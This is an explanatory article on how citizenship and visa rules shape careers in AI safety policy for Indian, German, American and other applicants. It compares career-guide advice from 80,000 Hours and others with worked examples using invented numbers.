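People can usually work for their own government, and for many this is the simplest way into public service. How open a country's AI institute is to foreign nationals depends largely on which organisation employs its staff.

Canada runs its AI Safety Institute within the federal government. Under the Public Service Employment Act, citizens and permanent residents get preference over other applicants when departments recruit from the public. A permanent resident therefore competes on the same terms as a citizen, unlike a green card holder in the US. Singapore based its AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University, and universities there routinely hire foreign researchers.

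India has set up its AI Safety Institute as a network of universities and other partners. The country's elite administrative service accepts only Indian citizens. India doesn't allow dual citizenship, so Indians who naturalise elsewhere lose access to that service and to most other government jobs at home. Overseas Citizen of India status, which India offers to former citizens, generally doesn't restore that access.

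International organisations also have nationality rules. The OECD, a Paris-based body that developed widely used principles for AI policy, generally recruits citizens of its member countries, which include the US, the UK, Germany and Japan but not India or Singapore. The United Nations hires from all its member states and tries to spread posts among them, but its entry-level Young Professionals Programme is open only to citizens of countries on a list that changes each year.

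### Remote work

A researcher in Bangalore can write for a Washington think tank without a US visa, because she is not working in the US. The think tank needs a lawful way to pay her, usually by hiring her as a contractor or through a company that employs people abroad on its behalf. Some programmes, such as the Wilson Center's remote fellowship, are for people outside the US.

Remote staff miss the informal meetings through which many policy researchers get to know officials. Government jobs are much harder to do from another country. AISI, for example, allows only occasional remote work from overseas.

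### Three applicants with the same skills

Suppose an Indian, a German and an American have each spent five years testing AI models. Each holds one passport and has always lived in their home country.

| Employer | Indian | German | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical job without SC | Yes, with a visa | Yes, with a visa | Yes, with a visa |
| AISI, policy job | Yes, with permission to work | No | No |
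| EU AI Office | No | Yes, with a second EU language | No |
| Own government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OECD | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Brussels think tank | With a work permit | Yes | With a work permit |

Suppose all three take technical jobs at AISI in 2027 that need no SC. By 2032 each has lived in the UK for five years, which is enough for SC even on the stricter figure. The Indian could have moved into an unreserved policy post at any time, if her visa allowed it, but the German and the American would probably have to become British citizens first.

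UK government guidance has required five years' lawful residence for naturalisation, or three for the spouse of a British citizen. Most applicants must first obtain settled status. In 2025 ministers proposed doubling the usual wait for that status from five years to ten, so 2032 may be too early to expect citizenship.

Once naturalised, all three could apply for most of the posts reserved for UK nationals. The German and the American could keep their original citizenship and so remain eligible for jobs at the AI Office and US federal agencies respectively. The Indian would have to give up her Indian citizenship.

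## How do career guides say nationality should affect the choice?

80,000 Hours and several rival career guides treat nationality mainly as something that raises or lowers the influence a person can expect to have. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible, publishes some of the most detailed guidance on AI policy jobs. It and these rival guides come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping others achieve the most.

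### What 80,000 Hours has advised since 2019

80,000 Hours wrote *Working in US AI policy* (2019) for Americans and addressed everyone else in one bracketed sentence. It originally told them that AI policy might still be a good option, but that some of the best long-term posts in the US "won't be open to you".

The staff had based the article on conversations with US officials, congressional staffers, outside advisers and researchers at AI companies. These people knew how Americans get into government, but were less able to judge what a German could achieve in Brussels. When a reader asked about the EU, the reply was that policy work there could be valuable, though few if any of the top AI companies were based in the EU, and that British citizens might do better to focus on British policy.

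In July 2023 80,000 Hours softened its warning to say that the best US posts "may be much harder for you to get", although the law had not changed. The new wording suits people who might become US citizens, and the revised article especially encourages them to consider US policy. For people who will remain foreigners, the older wording is the suitable one. The article also suggests academia, think tanks, the British civil service, or becoming a specialist on China and AI. The civil service is a realistic option for Indians and Canadians with permission to work in the UK but, since Brexit, not for most Germans.

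Another recommendation in the same article may be more useful to foreigners, because AI companies sponsor visas. 80,000 Hours advised anyone who could get a policy job at a leading AI company to prefer it to a similarly senior job in Washington. It now warns in *AI policy and strategy research* that people who work at these companies may have real influence over how the companies handle risk, but may also help them build more capable AI.

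80,000 Hours' 2023 career review, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, said non-citizens could either avoid jobs that require citizenship or move to the US and begin the long process of getting it. The review also recommended the diversity visa lottery, a yearly draw for green cards among people from countries that send few immigrants to the US. Entering takes little effort, but the odds are poor, and applicants should check that the government is still running the lottery.

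More recent guides describe the rules more precisely. According to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *AI policy in the US government*, most federal jobs require citizenship, many think tanks accept non-citizens, and green card holders can get some jobs in Congress, though with more difficulty. That agrees with the official sources. For details, 80,000 Hours refers non-citizens to a guide from Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website that the Horizon Institute runs.

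80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, one of the newer reviews, warns that some government roles, especially in military or intelligence work, require citizenship and a clearance. Civilian jobs testing AI models for the US government usually aren't open to everyone either, because the general limits on hiring non-citizens apply whether or not a job involves secrets. A foreign engineer who read only the review's warning could wrongly assume that they are.

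#### Advice on other governments

Career guides offer much less help to people who want to work for a government outside the US. The fullest advice still seems to be a 2023 career review by 80,000 Hours, which judged such work generally less impactful in expectation than US government work, but complementary to it. Britain might set an example that American officials follow. Any fairly rich country could fund safety research, and a neutral one might ease tensions between the US and China. The EU's data protection law had already changed how companies behave outside Europe, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, and its AI rules might do the same.

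80,000 Hours wrote this before the UK set up AISI and before the EU adopted the AI Act. Its newer review of research careers includes a think tank that advises the UK government, but the government research teams it lists are all American. AISI's omission is surprising because it hires foreign engineers and researchers, though 80,000 Hours says the list is incomplete. 80,000 Hours updated its review of China-related careers more recently, in February 2026, according to its *Topic archive*.

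### The case for moving to the US

The main argument for moving to the US is that its government has legal authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over important parts of the chip supply chain, so a little influence there might be worth more than a lot elsewhere.

To show what a senior official might control, 80,000 Hours divided the US discretionary federal budget by the roughly 4,000 political appointees and got $425 million a year for each. It acknowledges that this counts the same money several times. It expects the typical person in AI policy to have little impact, but recommends the career because a few people might have a very large one. A foreigner who moves to the US takes the same gamble, but has to wait years for the chance to enter government.

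Waiting for citizenship may hold back a foreigner's career less than it seems. 80,000 Hours advises even Americans against starting in a junior civil service job. It prefers routes such as a master's degree, a think tank, a fellowship or a job in Congress, and foreigners can take the first two. Political appointees often come from think tanks, universities and industry, while the career managers just below them have mostly risen within government. Someone who naturalises in mid-career therefore probably has a better chance of a political appointment than of a senior career post.

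Some advisers rightly say that citizenship is a bigger barrier than the security clearance, which most people can hope to get once they have naturalised. A foreigner who intends to become a citizen therefore has little reason to avoid national security policy, unless they have close ties to a country such as China.

*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* (2020) is the most detailed comparison of the two choices. Its anonymous author had been thinking about AI governance careers for about a year, had attended a workshop and had talked to people in the field. The author called much of the analysis "fairly superficial". The author ranked careers in US national security policy above those in European foreign policy or British technology policy and, with less confidence, above those in EU regulation. The author's reasons were that the US had more global influence and more advanced AI, and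 that its government and think tanks offered more jobs and faster promotion.

The author allowed six to ten years for naturalisation, which looks optimistic for someone who arrives as a student and depends on an employer for a green card. The ranking was also provisional, because far fewer people were working on these problems in Europe and each newcomer there might matter more. The author thought "the balance might flip" if hundreds of effective altruists went into US policy and only a few into European policy.

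### The case for staying

People who stay in their home country can enter government at the start of their careers. According to the 2020 guide, people in foreign and security policy should nearly always work for their own country. Even Europeans who hope to work at NATO or the EU's diplomatic service would do well to start in a national ministry, because governments lend staff to both bodies and fill most of the top jobs with their own staff. It is harder to move from either body into a national ministry.

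*Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* concedes that smaller countries can't regulate American AI companies. But their governments could endorse a treaty against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), ban the most advanced AI development at home, or fund research into how to check that companies obey the rules. A country with no leading AI companies would give up little by adopting such a ban. Campaigners in Washington face lobbyists with tens of millions of dollars, but the opposition may be weaker elsewhere.

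The author also describes a simulation in which three teams played the US, China and the EU. AI companies largely ignored the EU's policies, but near the end the EU proposed a treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, and the US and China signed it. This was a single game at a conference, and the author doesn't claim it predicts anything. The better evidence is that host countries have shaped international meetings. Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start an international process on AI rules, and the author thinks France did harm by moving its 2025 AI summit away from safety.

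The value of staying depends on the country. A German can choose between Berlin and Brussels. Lamparita, a Latin American writer, asked in *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* (January 2026) whether people there would need to migrate to the US to make a big impact. A Brazilian with no second passport can't work for the EU institutions, so she has more to gain from moving than a German does, unless she wants to do research she could do from anywhere.

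### Comparative advantage in numbers

Guides often use comparative advantage to settle such questions. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they would give up less valuable work to do it than anyone else would, so it may not be the job they do best. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018) argues that the idea matters mainly when people are coordinating to fill a limited number of jobs, and that otherwise each person should take the job in which they would add the most.

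In an example with invented numbers, an American would do 10 units of good in US policy and can't get EU jobs. A German would do 5 units in US policy, where she can't enter government for years, and 4 in EU policy.

| The German's choice | American adds | German adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, with places for everyone | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| US policy, displacing someone who would have done 4 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
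| EU policy | 10 | 4 | 14 |

If there are US jobs for everyone, the German should move, because she would do 15 units of good there and 14 if she stayed. She should stay if jobs are scarce and she would displace someone nearly as good, because the net benefit of moving falls to 11. She is still better at US policy than at EU policy, but she is easier to replace there. With these numbers, moving is the better choice only if the person she displaces would have done less than 1 unit of good.

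The German has to make the same adjustment for Brussels. If she takes an EU job from someone who would have done 3.5 units of good, she adds only half a unit there, less than she would add even in the crowded US. Displaced candidates also find other work. If the candidate she displaces in Washington does 3 units of good elsewhere, her move there adds 4 units in all, the same as an EU job with no rival candidate.

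Few applicants could fill in such a table. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* reports from its author's experience recruiting for the Centre for Effective Altruism that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them, because they rarely know who else is applying. It recommends applying and letting the employer compare candidates. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how much better you are than the next candidate, and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job.

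An employer that will pay to sponsor a foreigner's visa probably thinks she is well ahead of the best American applicant. A job offer with sponsorship is therefore useful evidence that she wouldn't be displacing someone nearly as good.

### How crowded is each place?

In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought US AI policy was far from having too many people. It wanted at least 20 people in senior posts who understood advanced AI, and guessed that a typical entrant had a 10% chance of reaching such a post, so it thought about 200 people should try. It accepted that each extra person would add less. Interest in AI policy has grown a great deal since, and there seems to be no good count of how many people have entered the field in the US or Europe.

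The EU AI Office had trouble filling jobs in 2025, which suggests that a qualified European hired there would displace few strong candidates. But Michael Aird, who listed ways EU law could affect AI risk in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (2022), thought the EU was probably already getting enough attention from people in AI governance.

80,000 Hours also considers US state government jobs less competitive than federal ones, and recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington State in particular. Green card holders have the further advantage of being able to start state jobs sooner than federal ones.

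### Who has power over AI companies?

The 2020 guide expected the EU to have less influence than the US over leading AI developers, and that influence to shrink. It predicted that the EU would soon pass its main AI law, that later decisions would probably be "less decisive", and that the next major law might not come for 10 to 20 years. Europeans who began training in 2020 would therefore arrive too late to influence the main law.

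The law took longer than that. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. Some of its most important powers took effect only in August 2026, when the Commission became able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test models and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. These powers cover American companies that offer their models in the EU.

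The forecast was wrong about the timing and probably about the importance of what followed. Officials now have to decide which companies to investigate and which safety measures are good enough, and the AI Office was recruiting people for this work in 2026. The law was also unsettled again by November 2025, when the Commission proposed amendments.

The author's broader judgement, that the US has more influence over these companies, is still plausible, because the Commission's powers are new and it may hesitate to use them against American firms. But for years after moving to Washington, a German can only try to persuade the people who hold the US government's powers, whereas at the AI Office she could help to use the EU's powers from her first contract.

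### What a failed move would cost

Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that improve a person's later options. In policy, much of it is local. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* pointed out that a strong network in Berlin is much less help in finding a job in Washington than in finding another one in Berlin. A German who spends six years in Washington, fails to get a green card and has to go home faces the same problem in reverse.

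Starting again in the German civil service would be especially hard, because people there tend to stay for life and seldom switch to or from think tanks. Researchers risk less, because their publications and credentials count in most countries. A foreigner who isn't sure of getting a green card could therefore protect herself by doing research that European employers would also value, such as work on testing AI models.

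Marrying an American makes the route to US citizenship shorter and more certain, but someone with a partner in Berlin or elderly parents in Delhi may not want to stay away for a decade. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (2025) warns that people poorly suited to a policy job often burn out, and a foreigner who burns out may lose her visa along with the job.

### What if the important decisions come soon?

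The German's 5 units in US policy could be an average over a 20-year career. She might do 3 units of good a year for ten years outside government, then 7 a year for ten years as a citizen, compared with 4 a year throughout in EU policy. If she starts in 2029 and naturalises in 2039, she will have done 30 units by then, compared with 40 in EU policy. She would catch up in 2042, and by 2049 she would have done 100 units, compared with 80 in EU policy.

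If she never becomes a citizen, she does only 60. With these invented figures, moving is the better choice only if she has a more than 50% chance of naturalising by 2039.

This calculation treats every year as equally important, but according to 80,000 Hours, many people in AI policy think the best time to act is before AI systems become very powerful, which may be quite soon. It advises people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, so by about 2030, to choose routes that get them into AI policy quickly. If they are right, the German's better years in the US government would come too late, so she should compare 3 units in the US with 4 in the EU and stay in the EU.

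She might still move if she thought she could do more than 4 units of good a year at a Washington think tank. Governments turn to outside experts in a crisis, as they turned to biosecurity specialists when COVID-19 arrived, and an expert who already knows the right officials can influence policy without being an official herself. That is a reason to move for a job that is valuable now, rather than to get a passport in 2039.

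Most of the fast routes that 80,000 Hours recommends, such as TechCongress, the Horizon Fellowship and staff jobs in Congress, are largely closed to newcomers from abroad. A short master's degree in the US is still open to them. A German who began a one-year course in 2027 could be working at a Washington think tank in 2028, but might then have only a year to find a visa sponsor.
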